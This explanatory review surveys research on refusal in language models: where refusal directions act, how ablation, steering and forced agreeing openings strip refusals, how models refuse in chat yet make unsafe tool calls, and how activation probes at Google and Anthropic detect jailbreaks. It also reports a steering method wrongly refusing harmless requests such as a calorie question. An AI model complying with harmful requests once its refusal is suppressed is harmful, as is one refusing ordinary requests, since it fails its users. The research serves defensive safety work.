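Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, compared where a direction can be read with where it has an effect. An audio language model connects a speech front end to a text model that already has safety training. Foo and Lee turned 588 harmful text requests into synthetic speech and paired each with a harmless request on a similar subject. For each layer they tested, they computed a difference-in-means direction and ablated it in that layer alone, whereas Arditi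 and colleagues had removed theirs from every layer. They then measured the refusal margin at the first token of the reply, using kinds of harm that were not used to compute the directions.

In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which has 28 layers, the margin for harmful requests averaged 6.85 before ablation. At that value, a refusal opening is about 900 times as likely as a compliant one. The table gives the change in margin after ablation.

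| Where the direction was ablated | Change in refusal margin |
|---|---|
| Speech front end, where it joins the text model | −0.01 |
| Layer 8 | −0.10 |
| Layer 14 | −2.51 |
| Layer 16 | −7.10 |
| Layer 17 | −9.19 |
| Layer 20 | −5.43 |

The direction separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly at every layer probed, with an AUC of at least 0.997. But ablating it at layer 8 had about one-seventieth of the effect of ablating it at layer 16. Ablating random directions changed the margin by no more than 0.02.

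Layer 8 may still contribute to the decision. When Foo and Lee ablated the directions in layers 8 to 15 together, the margin fell by 6.01. Ablating a single early layer may hide its contribution if later layers rebuild the signal, an effect called self-repair. But layer 15 has a large effect by itself, which could account for most of the drop.

The harmless requests came from templates and the harmful ones did not, so the directions may partly reflect phrasing. With more natural harmless requests, the effect at layer 16 shrank to −1.79, but it was still much larger than the effect at layer 8, which was −0.03.

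Most of the refusal mechanism seems to come from the text model. A direction computed from written requests worked 99% as well on speech as one computed from speech. Blanking the output of the front end's encoder lowered the margin by 4.7, so the front end also matters, but none of the directions tested in it had much influence.

A large change in the margin may not change the reply. In four audio models, ablation lowered the margin by 5.6 to 7.7. Ablation turned 75% of refusals into harmful answers in Qwen2.5-Omni, 49% in Voxtral, 10% in Ultravox and none in DeSTA. Ultravox and DeSTA started with higher margins, so many of their replies may still have been more likely to open with a refusal after ablation.

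Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, found a similar place in the text model Qwen2.5-7B, where the most effective refusal direction came from layer 15. They scored about 261,000 connections between the model's components by how much each contributed to the signal along this direction. Cutting the top 3,000 reduced refusals of harmful requests from 94% to 20%, while cutting random connections had hardly any effect. They then restored only the signal's original strength at layer 15, a single number for each token of the prompt, which recovered 94% of the lost refusal log-odds.

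Nearly all of the effect that those 3,000 connections have on refusal therefore passes through the signal at layer 15. But the researchers chose the connections because they feed that signal, so they probably left out any route to refusal that bypasses it.

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu also traced how steering at layer 15 affects the reply. Steering against refusal cut refusals from 98% to 3%, and still cut them to 9% when its effect could pass through only 8,000 later connections, about 4% of the total. They caution that these connections aren't necessarily the ones that produce refusal in an unmodified model.

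Together, these studies suggest a plausible sequence in which attention detects harm early, middle layers form the signal that the reply depends on, and late MLPs turn that signal into words. But none of them traces the whole sequence in one model, and the layer numbers come from different models and kinds of test.

### The opening of the reply

A model computes new activations for every token it writes, so the decision can be located at a particular token as well as in a part of the network. Researchers usually look at the token just before the reply. In six Qwen models, Weng and colleagues found that the MLPs pushed strongly towards refusal just before the first word of the visible answer, whether or not the model had reasoned first.

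Qi and colleagues argued in 2025 that safety alignment is shallow, meaning that it depends mainly on the first few tokens of the reply. If those tokens don't begin a refusal, the model tends to go on answering. Kwon studied what happens inside the model when an attack exploits this by forcing the reply to open with words of agreement. The main experiments used four small chat models, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters.

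In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the attack cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. Kwon trained a probe on the last token of the prompt to score harm from 0 to 1. The harmful requests that the model now answered scored 0.975 on average, against 0.055 for harmless ones. In all four models, the harmful requests that the attack got the models to answer scored between 0.91 and 0.98, about as high as requests that the models normally refuse.

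The attack could not have altered these scores, because the model computes the activations for the prompt before the forced words appear. Detectors that read the prompt can catch the attack for the same reason. As with persona jailbreaks, a strong internal harm signal did not guarantee a refusal, but it still had some influence. With a milder forced opening, the model still refused 41 of 70 harmful requests, and the harm score predicted which ones with an AUC of 0.63 to 0.72.

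The probe's high scores also depend on where the prompts come from. It was trained on AdvBench and Alpaca, and its average score was 0.97 for harmful AdvBench prompts but only 0.49 for unsafe XSTest prompts. Harmless XSTest prompts that sound dangerous scored 0.21, so the probe was not just reacting to alarming words. Adding a second source of harmful prompts to its training raised the average for unsafe XSTest prompts to 0.89, but the probe then flagged 64% of the harmless ones, up from 12%. These results don't undermine the comparison within AdvBench, but they limit how far the scores can be used as a measure of harm in general.

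### Restoring refusal during the attack

Kwon next added the harmfulness direction to the reply's activations during the attack. The tests used 100 harmful requests and covered the forced words and the 18 tokens the model wrote after them.

| Part of the reply that received the direction | Refusals |
|---|---|
| None | 3% |
| A single token at the onset | 9% |
| First half | 42% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
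| Whole reply | 41% |

Changing the first half of the reply was therefore as effective as changing all of it, and changing the second half had almost no effect. The first half includes the forced words, which were essential. When Kwon left them out and changed only the tokens the model had written, refusals came back in at most 3% of cases. The evidence thus points to the forced opening and the few tokens after it, and does not show that the model keeps making the decision throughout the first half of its reply.

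Part of the recovery comes from disturbing the model in any direction. In a related test, the harmfulness direction restored 48% of refusals, while random directions of the same size restored 14% on average and 60% at most. The harmfulness direction also made the model refuse 12% of harmless requests. When Kwon computed the direction from separate prompts, it restored 42%, against 13% for random directions, so the effect does not depend on computing the direction from the test prompts.

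Replacing the entire activation at the start of the reply with the average from harmful prompts restored refusal in every case, but so did a control that used the average from harmless prompts. The effect was therefore not specific to harmful prompts. Any such replacement stopped the forced opening from suppressing refusal, and the model went back to refusing.

The model's activations during a refusal gave better control over refusals than the harmfulness direction did. Kwon averaged the activations in the first half of replies with and without the attack, then added the difference between the two averages to new replies under attack. Refusals rose to 74%, while a random change of the same size produced none. Refusals of harmless requests rose only from 12% to 18%. Results were similar in Phi-3-mini, where refusals reached 69%, compared with 2% for the random change.

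### Continuing the text or suppressing safety

The forced opening might work by suppressing refusal, or the model might just be continuing the preceding text. Kwon tested this by blocking attention from the early tokens of the reply to the forced words. In the chat version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, this raised the refusal rate from 3% to 24%. When Kwon blocked the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt instead, the rate was 1%.

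The base version has had no safety training, so it has no trained refusal to suppress. The same cut still reduced harmful content in its replies from 64% to 25%, while the matched control left it at 64%. The cut had a similar effect on a base model with 7 billion parameters, where harmful content fell from 68% to 30%. The opening's influence on the rest of the reply therefore seems to come mainly from ordinary text prediction. Safety training affects what happens when that influence is removed, because the chat model can then refuse.

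This fallback was less apparent in the 7-billion-parameter chat model. The attack was weaker there, as the model still refused 24% of harmful requests, and cutting attention to the opening did not increase refusals. In a 14-billion-parameter model, the attack lowered refusals from 100% to 15%. Larger models can therefore also give harmful answers despite strong harm readings, but most of the causal evidence comes from Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-3-mini.

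### Readable without a clean handle

Kwon returned to the milder opening, which had produced 41 refusals and 29 harmful answers, to look for the decision separately from harm. All 70 requests were harmful and had the same forced opening, so neither harm nor the opening could explain the difference in outcome. A probe that could weight every number in the activation predicted the outcome with an AUC of about 0.85. The best single difference-in-means direction, from a search over every layer and the first four tokens, reached 0.73. With only 70 requests, the size of this gap is uncertain, but its 95% interval, 0.05 to 0.33, excludes zero.

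Adding a direction computed from the difference between refused and answered requests restored at most 7% of refusals under the full attack. The harmfulness direction had a stronger effect, but when Kwon added it at every token, including the prompt, the model refused 40% of harmless requests as well as 58% of harmful ones. When Kwon added it only to the reply, the model refused 12% of harmless requests and 48% of harmful ones. Changing the prompt's activations probably made the model represent harmless requests as harmful.

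The full probe also beat the best single direction by 0.06 to 0.10 in Qwen models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, but in SmolLM2-1.7B it scored lower, at 0.81 against 0.83. SmolLM2 refuses only 63% of harmful requests even without an attack. Kwon suggests that a weaker tendency to refuse may need fewer dimensions, but no experiment has tested this yet.

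## Tool calls, forced choices and reasoning before the answer

Most of the experiments so far ended with a written reply that either refused or complied. Chat models now also call software tools, pick letters in multiple-choice tests and write out long reasoning before they answer. A refusal signal found in ordinary chat could fail in these settings because the new format stops it from forming, or because it forms but something else determines the output. Restoring the signal helps to distinguish these cases. If harmful output gets through because the signal is missing, adding it back should bring back the refusals. If the signal is present but overridden, it should already be nearly as strong as in an ordinary refusal, and strengthening it should change little.

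### Refusing in words and acting anyway

To let a model use tools, a developer lists functions in the prompt, such as one that retrieves a patient's record. The model can then reply in text or write a structured call, which other software carries out. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that refuse a harmful request in chat also avoid making the matching tool call. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful, and grouped them into sets of three, with one plain chat prompt, one with tools, and one with tools and added pressure to comply. Each of the five models, which had 7 to 70 billion parameters, received 384 harmful sets.

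Twenty fixed rules decided which calls were unsafe. A rule might fire when the model requests protected health data, or when it enters an excuse for skipping a required approval in place of the approval. The rules fired on only 1.4–3.4% of runs with harmless requests. The table shows how often the models made an unsafe call after refusing the same request in chat.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, as a share of those refused | Same, with added pressure |
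|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 11% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 10% |

Qwen and Llama refused equally often in chat, yet Qwen made more than twice as many unsafe tool calls. A low rate of tool calls isn't always reassuring. Command R called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, but all of those calls were unsafe. A safety reminder in the system prompt lowered the rate of unsafe calls from 25% to 3% in Gemma, but only from 63% to 39% in Qwen.

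### Restoring the chat signal

Gupta and colleagues then computed a difference-in-means direction from harmful and harmless chat prompts and measured its strength just before the model's output. On harmful requests, the signal was weaker with tools than without them in four of the five models, while Llama showed no clear change. In all five, a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call, with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.86. This pattern is consistent with a missing signal, so the researchers restored it by setting its strength on each harmful request with tools to its value on the matching chat prompt.

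| Model | Unsafe calls that stopped | Replaced by a safe call | Replaced by no call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 24% | 9% | 15% |
| Mistral-7B | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 34% | 6% | 29% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 90% | 3% | 87% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13% | 3% | 9% |

The patch failed to prevent most unsafe calls in every model except Gemma, where it prevented 90%, but that figure comes from only about 40 calls. Where the patch worked, it mostly stopped the model from making any call. Of the calls that the patched models still made, 80–96% were unsafe. The signal therefore affects whether a model acts much more than how safely it acts.

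The weakened signal can't be the only cause of the unsafe calls, because restoring it would then have stopped nearly all of them. The model may also represent refusal along other directions, or at layers and tokens that the patch did not change. In Llama, the signal had not fallen on average, so the patch had little to restore. Llama also seems to separate harmful from harmless requests differently when it has tools, since the direction computed from tool prompts had a cosine similarity of only 0.21 with the chat direction, compared with 0.74 to 0.80 in Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. Llama could therefore have a refusal signal that a measurement based on the chat direction would miss.

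The chat direction may also have been a poor choice. Ablating it in ordinary chat lowered refusals in three models but raised them in Gemma and Qwen (from 78% to 94% in Qwen). It came from layers 81–84% of the way through the models, and Arditi and colleagues had left the last fifth of layers out of their search. A better direction might have stopped more of the calls. The experiment shows that this particular signal is not a complete bottleneck for tool calls, but a fuller version of it might be.

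In Mistral and Llama, steering along the direction strongly enough to stop nearly all unsafe calls also stopped 87–90% of harmless ones. In Qwen, it garbled half of the outputs. Gentler steering in Mistral cut unsafe calls from 27% to 17% of harmful requests without reducing harmless tool use.

### The same request through another channel

The prompts with tools in that study were also worded differently, so the tools themselves may not have caused the unsafe calls. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) kept the weights and the text of each request the same and changed only the context around the request. It tested eight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a safety benchmark for models that act through tools.

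Researchers measured refusals in four settings that moved from chat to tool use. The first was ordinary chat. The second added a system prompt that described the model as an autonomous assistant. The third made the tools visible but still asked for an answer in prose, and the fourth told the model to carry out the task with the tools. Refusal rates fell by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points from the first setting to the last. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rate was 94% in the first setting, 96% in the second, 40% in the third and 10% in the fourth.

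Describing the model as an assistant had no consistent effect on refusals, but making the tools visible lowered them in all eight models. Tool visibility accounted for 35–88% of the total drop, or 23–62% without a sentence that encouraged tool calls. Some of the drop may come from scoring, because a program checked the tool calls while a judge model checked the prose answers.

The models still represented harm when they had tools. A harmfulness direction computed from chat prompts separated harmful from harmless tool prompts with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.91, and a direction computed from tool prompts worked about as well on chat. But the two directions had cosine similarities of only 0.22 to 0.71 and depended on partly different MLP neurons. In the seven models where the comparison was possible, disabling the neurons most specific to one type of prompt weakened the harmfulness signal for that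 type more than disabling the other type's neurons did.

Rodríguez and colleagues then compared refusal rates for requests with similar harmfulness readings. In chat, the models refused even when the reading was low, while with tools they mostly refused only above a much higher threshold. For the third of requests with the lowest readings, the refusal rate was 43 to 98 percentage points higher in chat. This suggests that the signal is present but not acted on, although the threshold is a correlation and does not show that the models use the signal to decide. Refusals with tools were also easier to break, both by ablating refusal directions and by an automated jailbreak search with the same budget in chat and with tools.

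The chat signal gets weaker with tools while harm stays readable. This can happen if readings fall for harmless requests as well as harmful ones, because the two can then still be told apart. Rodríguez and colleagues found that tools shifted activations along the harmfulness direction no more than along random directions, which suggests a general shift of this kind. A harmful request could then stand out among tool prompts and still fall short of the level that triggers refusal in chat. Ifebi and colleagues found the same mismatch for requests in languages such as Turkish and Hindi.

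### Answering with a letter

A multiple-choice test leaves even less room for a refusal. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. When they removed the options and asked each question eight or ten times, Llama refused in about 10% of its replies and Qwen in about 1%. When they restored the options and told the models to output only a letter, the models almost never refused. The models' accuracy was about the same on the questions they had mostly refused as on the rest, so lack of knowledge cannot explain the earlier refusals.

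In Llama, the refusal signal largely disappeared when questions were put in multiple-choice form. At layer 11, activations for the open-ended questions that the model usually refused had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction. In multiple-choice form, the same questions had a similarity of about 0.035, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. Plainly harmful requests reached 0.34, so even the open-ended questions gave a fairly weak signal. Qwen showed a similar but much weaker pattern, based on 67 questions.

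Epifantsev and colleagues propose that picking an answer letter is a fast process that suppresses a slower one leading to refusal. They estimated the model's likely next token at each layer. In Llama, the probability of the correct letter rose abruptly between layers 15 and 18. When the prompt had no answer options, the probability of the usual first word of a refusal rose gradually from about layer 11.

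A test for competition disabled the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters. The probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of a refusal opening rose from below 0.01 to 0.05. Disabling random heads in the same layers had almost no effect. In Qwen, refusal did not return.

Competition from these heads can explain only a small part of the effect. When the prompt contained the question and options but no instruction to answer with a letter, Llama's probability of opening with a refusal was about 0.5. Adding the instruction cut it to 0.05. The refusal signal was already low at layer 11, before any letter had become likely, and the heads the researchers disabled are in layers 24 to 31. It seems more likely that the instruction stops most of the signal from forming and the letter heads then compete with what is left. This makes forced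 choice the best example of a missing refusal signal, at least in Llama. The study measured only refusal, so the model may still recognise the harm.

### Reasoning before the answer

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, which gives them a chance to reconsider but doesn't reliably make them safer. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) tested Qwen3 models on 2,000 harmful requests and found more harmful answers with reasoning switched on, with the widest gap in the largest model. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found a mixed effect in four models with about 7 to 20 billion parameters. Reasoning left the usual outcome unchanged for 70–97% of prompts. Three models became more compliant with both harmful and harmless requests, while GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both.

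One reason may be that the outcome is often predictable before the reasoning starts. Ri and colleagues trained a probe on the activation at the first token of the reasoning, and it predicted whether the final answer would be a refusal with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.95. Knowing which token it was barely helped the prediction. The gap between the activations of refusing and complying runs narrowed through the middle of the reasoning and widened again towards the end.

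The models rarely changed their decision partway through their reasoning. When the researchers kept only the first fifth of the reasoning and sampled eight answers from it, the answers nearly always agreed on whether to refuse. In 15–34% of runs, the reasoning switched at least once between favouring refusal and favouring compliance, but 71–92% of these switches had no significant effect on how likely the model was to refuse.

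Early reasoning can still determine whether a model refuses. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) sampled five pieces of reasoning for each of 1,946 prompts, then five answers from each piece. In all four models they tested, the answers varied much less once the reasoning was fixed. For each model, they then examined the 32 prompts whose outcome depended most on the reasoning. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained to imitate the reasoning of the larger DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence often determined the outcome. For one harmful request, the average compliance score was 0.98 out of 1 when the first sentence treated the question as the model's own, and 0 when it noted that somebody was asking.

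GPT-OSS-20B settled more gradually, which fits Reblitz-Richardson's finding that supplied reasoning can reverse its refusals. The results are compatible with those of Ri and colleagues, who included many prompts with clear outcomes, whereas Yamaguchi and colleagues chose prompts that could go either way.

### Refusal carried by the text

Once a model has written down reasons to refuse, changing its activations does not erase them, and they can still influence what it writes next. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, measured this effect in R1-Distill-Llama-8B by taking 100 harmful requests that the model refused and steering it away from refusal along a difference-in-means direction.

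| Steering during the answer | Reasoning | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Original | 39% |
| Yes | None | 70% |
| Yes | Rewritten under steering | 94% |
| No | Rewritten under steering | 48% |

With the original reasoning, steering failed to make the model answer most of the requests. With reasoning it had written under steering, the model answered almost half of them even after the steering stopped. The reasoning text therefore also affects whether the model refuses, so refusal in this model does not depend on the direction alone. The 70% figure is harder to interpret because the researchers report no run with neither reasoning nor steering, and removing the reasoning may have raised compliance by itself.

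Ablation also increased harmful answers less reliably in the four models that Yamaguchi and colleagues studied than in ordinary chat models. It typically reduced the models' performance on reasoning benchmarks by 5–30%.

### A drop at the start or at the end

Two studies of the same distilled models disagree about when the refusal signal is lost. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared R1-distilled reasoning models of 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters with ordinary chat models from the same families. It measured the signal in both along refusal directions taken from the chat models' attention heads. While the models processed harmful requests, the readings from each reasoning model and its chat counterpart were partly aligned. At the first output token, the signal stayed strong in the chat models but dropped sharply in the reasoning models.

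When the researchers added the refusal direction at that token, harmful answers fell from 49.2% to 15.0% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 37.4% to 7.4% in the 8-billion one. This supports the idea that a missing signal causes many of the harmful answers. However, forcing the reasoning to begin with a single safety-related word worked about as well, cutting the rates to 20.1% and 4.5%. The start of the reasoning clearly affects the answer, but restoring the refusal direction is not the only way to change it.

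*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* reports nearly the opposite. Its probe gave high refusal scores throughout the reasoning, comparable with those of better-aligned models, but the scores dropped suddenly at the last few tokens before the answer. Well-aligned models showed little or no drop. Disabling the 3% of attention heads that most lowered the score reduced the rate of harmful answers to below 10%, which suggests that these heads suppress a refusal the model would otherwise give. Cutting the reasoning short also made the drop smaller and refusals more common.

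The two studies may have measured different things. The probe was trained on harmful requests that were refused and ordinary ones that were answered, so its training didn't separate harm from refusal. Its high scores during the reasoning could mean that the model still represented the request as harmful after the refusal signal had gone. The fall in scores at the end would then resemble the switch from a harm signal to a refusal signal that Zhao and colleagues saw just before a chat model's reply. No experiment has yet tested this by tracking both signals through the same reasoning.

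Readings at single tokens are also noisy. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, trained probes to predict harmful answers in seven reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. A probe that used only the latest token had an average AUC of 0.72, against about 0.92 for one that combined all the tokens so far. The single-token score, which runs from 0 to 1, changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next. An average over many prompts can still reveal a real drop, but a drop in one piece of reasoning is weak evidence because it may be noise.

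In some models, the internal signal for harmfulness weakens as the model reasons. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) tracked this signal sentence by sentence in s1.1-7B, a model trained to reason on harmless problems. When the model wrote a sentence justifying compliance, its harmfulness signal fell and its compliance signal rose. Getting the model to refuse after that would require more than making its answer depend on the harmfulness signal, because the signal itself has weakened.

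## Reading the signal to detect harmful requests

When a model fails to refuse a harmful request, its activations often still indicate that the request is harmful. Probes could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones under persona jailbreaks, when the opening of the response was forced, and when models had tools. Developers can use this signal even if the model does not act on it, by having other software read the activations and raise an alarm. Because models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, the alarm may still work after a jailbreak has lowered the refusal signal.

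### From activations to an alarm

The developer first chooses which activations to read. The choice may be a single token, such as the last one of the request, or every token in the conversation, and one layer or all of them. A linear probe that reads every token can combine them by averaging:

score = average of w·h over all tokens + b

h is the activation at one token, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. A standard function maps the score to a value between 0 and 1, and the detector raises an alarm if that value exceeds a threshold.

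Averaging token scores works badly on long inputs. Suppose a 1,000-token prompt contains a 10-token harmful request whose tokens score 8 each, while all the others score −1. The average is (80 − 990)/1,000 = −0.91, which looks harmless. The highest average over any 10 consecutive tokens is 8. But longer harmless prompts are more likely to contain a stretch that scores high by chance.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) ran into both problems when they built probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, as described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Some of their test prompts ran to hundreds of thousands of tokens, mostly code. A linear probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts. A probe that used the highest value of a running average missed 2%, but it flagged 14% of harmless long prompts. The probe they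 selected for further tests learns how much weight to give each token and takes the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens. It missed 3% of the attacks in long prompts and flagged 1.2% of the harmless ones.

Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also causes more false alarms, so the right setting depends on how bad each error is. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates on a separate set of prompts. They gave false alarms on ordinary requests a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks a weight of 2. They were thus much more willing to flag a harmless security question than an ordinary request.

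After an alarm, the software may block the request, pass it to a more accurate classifier, or alter the model's computation so that the model refuses.

### Why most alarms can be false

Low error rates can still produce mostly false alarms. On short prompts, the selected probe missed 8.6% of attacks and flagged 0.7% of ordinary requests. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one request in 10,000 is an attack. A million requests then contain 100 attacks and 999,900 ordinary requests, and the probe raises

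100 × 0.914 ≈ 91 true alarms
999,900 × 0.007 ≈ 7,000 false alarms

Only about 1.3% of the flagged requests are harmful. To raise that share to half, the probe could flag no more than about one ordinary request in 11,000. The AUC does not show this problem because it does not depend on how common each kind of request is.

Blocking every flagged request would therefore turn away about 77 innocent requests for each attack. Instead, a second classifier can check the flagged requests. When Kramár and colleagues prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model, to act as a classifier, it also missed 8.6% of short attacks, but it flagged only 0.3% of ordinary requests. If its mistakes were independent of the probe's, about 84 true and 21 false alarms would remain. This estimate is optimistic, since requests the probe misclassifies are probably hard for Flash to classify too. Flash flagged 14% of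 the harmless security questions, and at that rate nearly 1,000 false alarms would remain.

### Probes at Google and Anthropic

Both companies have built two-stage systems like this. The table shows error rates, in percent, from Google's tests, in which the probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Prompts | Averaging linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
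| Ordinary short requests flagged | 1.05 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4 | 6.7 | 14.1 |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Attacks in long prompts missed | 99.1 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5 | 2.4 | 8.7 |
| Attacks rewritten as narratives missed | 47.6 | 42.5 | 20.7 |

The selected probe's weighted error was 2.64%, slightly worse than Flash's 2.04%, but the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run because Gemini has already computed the activations. Kramár and colleagues then used the probe alone for clear cases and sent uncertain ones to Flash. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either classifier alone, and some combinations beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. The error bars on these comparisons are wide. Google has since deployed probes informed by these findings in user-facing versions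 of Gemini.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe Anthropic's system for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It targets jailbreaks that extract help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads every layer at every token, including those of Claude's reply, and keeps a running average of its scores. When the average crosses a threshold, the exchange goes to a text classifier made by fine-tuning a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores:

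final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Such a probe is hard to train because each label covers a whole exchange, and a harmful exchange may begin innocently. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave the most weight in training to the tokens that the probe scored as most harmful. The probe could then score an innocent opening as harmless without a penalty.

The system ran in the background on real traffic during December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system marked 0.05% of queries for refusal. Fewer than one in 100 escalated exchanges would have ended in a refusal, so the probe alone would have refused far too many. The system would have wrongly refused harmless queries in at most 0.05% of cases.

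The full system adds only 3.5% as much computation as its predecessor did. Anthropic estimates that this increases the computation needed to run the model by about 1%. The text classifier accounts for most of the increase. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

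They also paid people to attack the system. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, the attackers found one serious weakness, which let them get detailed answers to more than five of the eight target questions. None of their jailbreaks worked on all eight. The probe was also tested alone on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks. With its threshold set to flag 0.1% of a public collection of real chats, it let about 1.4% of the attacks succeed, nearly as few as the Haiku classifier, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The two work well together because their mistakes overlap less than those of two text classifiers.

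Recorded attacks are an easier test than live ones, because nobody designed them to beat the detector being tested. Anthropic gave a similar warning about its 2025 work on classifiers that need less computation. In that work, a detector that reused the model's activations and added one layer's worth of computation slightly outperformed a separate classifier with about 25% overhead.

### Latent Guard

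Google and Anthropic train their probes on labelled collections of prompts or exchanges. Latent Guard, the detector that Zhao and colleagues built from their harmfulness score, needs only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples to calculate its averages. It reads the last token of the request and classifies the request as harmful if the score is above zero. Zhao and colleagues did not tune this threshold and note that zero may not be the best value.

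The table compares Latent Guard with Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 3 on prompts that the guarded model had handled wrongly. Each cell gives the percentage of prompts that Latent Guard classified correctly, followed by the percentage for Llama Guard 3.

| Prompts | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks with optimised strings | 100 / 100 | 91.0 / 99.2 | 100 / 97.8 |
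| Jailbreaks by persuasive rewording | 41.6 / 0 | 65.0 / 6.8 | 75.0 / 17.8 |
| Jailbreaks with fixed templates | 100 / 76.0 | 100 / 50.0 | 53.5 / 91.4 |
| Harmless requests that the model refused | 100 / 84.4 | 78.5 / 50.0 | 91.6 / 50.0 |
| Harmful requests that the model answered | 93.9 / 45.5 | 59.3 / 37.3 | 54.6 / 59.4 |

Latent Guard did better in 11 of the 15 comparisons and worse in three. Persuasively reworded requests remain difficult to detect, which fits the earlier finding that such rewording sometimes lowers the harmfulness signal. The results for Qwen2 are much less consistent, and on fixed templates Latent Guard was little better than chance. The comparison leaves out the ordinary requests that make up nearly all real traffic, so it cannot show how many false alarms Latent Guard would raise in use.

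Latent Guard should keep working after harmful fine-tuning, which hardly changed the harmfulness score. This would be useful to a company that lets customers fine-tune models on its servers, but someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without the detector. The fine-tuning rewarded only compliant replies and did not specifically train the model to represent requests differently, so fine-tuning aimed at the detector would be a harder test.

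### Alarms that trigger a refusal

Blocking a request usually leaves the user with a stock message. Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSwitch*, instead use the alarm to make the model write a better refusal. One probe estimates the probability that the request is unsafe, and another the probability that the model will comply. SafeSwitch multiplies them:

P(harmful reply) = P(unsafe request) × P(compliance)

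If a request has a 0.9 probability of being unsafe and the model has a 0.3 probability of complying, the product is 0.27. This is below the threshold of 0.5, so SafeSwitch does nothing, because the model will probably refuse unaided. If the probability of compliance is 0.8, the product is 0.72, and SafeSwitch switches on a refusal head, a set of extra weights in the model's last step, where it turns activations into word probabilities. Han and colleagues trained these weights on refusals in which GPT-4 explained what was wrong with a request.

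The refusal head amounts to less than 6% of the model's parameters, and the rest of the model is unchanged. Harmful outputs fell by about 80% on safety benchmarks, while performance on ordinary questions stayed similar. The probes only determine when the method intervenes, and the new weights produce the refusals, so the method would work even if the signals the probes read had no influence on the original model's refusals.

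Luo, Wei and Zhao (2026), in *Detecting What Queries Seek*, use an alarm to switch steering on. Their method, FGAS, averages the MLP outputs in one layer over all the tokens of a request and compresses the result to a few dimensions. Like Latent Guard, it then compares the request with a harmful and a harmless average:

cos(request, harmful average) − cos(request, harmless average) ≥ θ

FGAS adds a refusal direction to the residual stream if the difference reaches the threshold θ, and otherwise leaves the model unchanged. Luo and colleagues compared FGAS with CAST, an earlier method that also steers selectively but reads the residual stream. They used five kinds of jailbreak and four tests of usefulness, which covered following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and harmless requests that sound dangerous.

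| Model | Jailbreaks resisted: unmodified / CAST / FGAS | Usefulness score: unmodified / CAST / FGAS |
|---|---|---|
| Phi4-mini | 66.4% / 97.6% / 97.8% | 83.3 / 74.8 / 81.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 44.0% / 98.6% / 97.4% | 82.9 / 60.8 / 81.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.0% / 92.2% / 98.0% | 89.0 / 85.0 / 87.4 |

The two methods stop similar numbers of jailbreaks in two of the models, but CAST does more damage to ordinary use. In Gemma, CAST cut accuracy on school mathematics from 84.7% to 24.7%, while FGAS left it at 84.3%. One of the questions CAST wrongly refused was about the calories in a bag of chips. If a detector rarely flags harmless requests, the developer can steer the model strongly on the requests it does flag.

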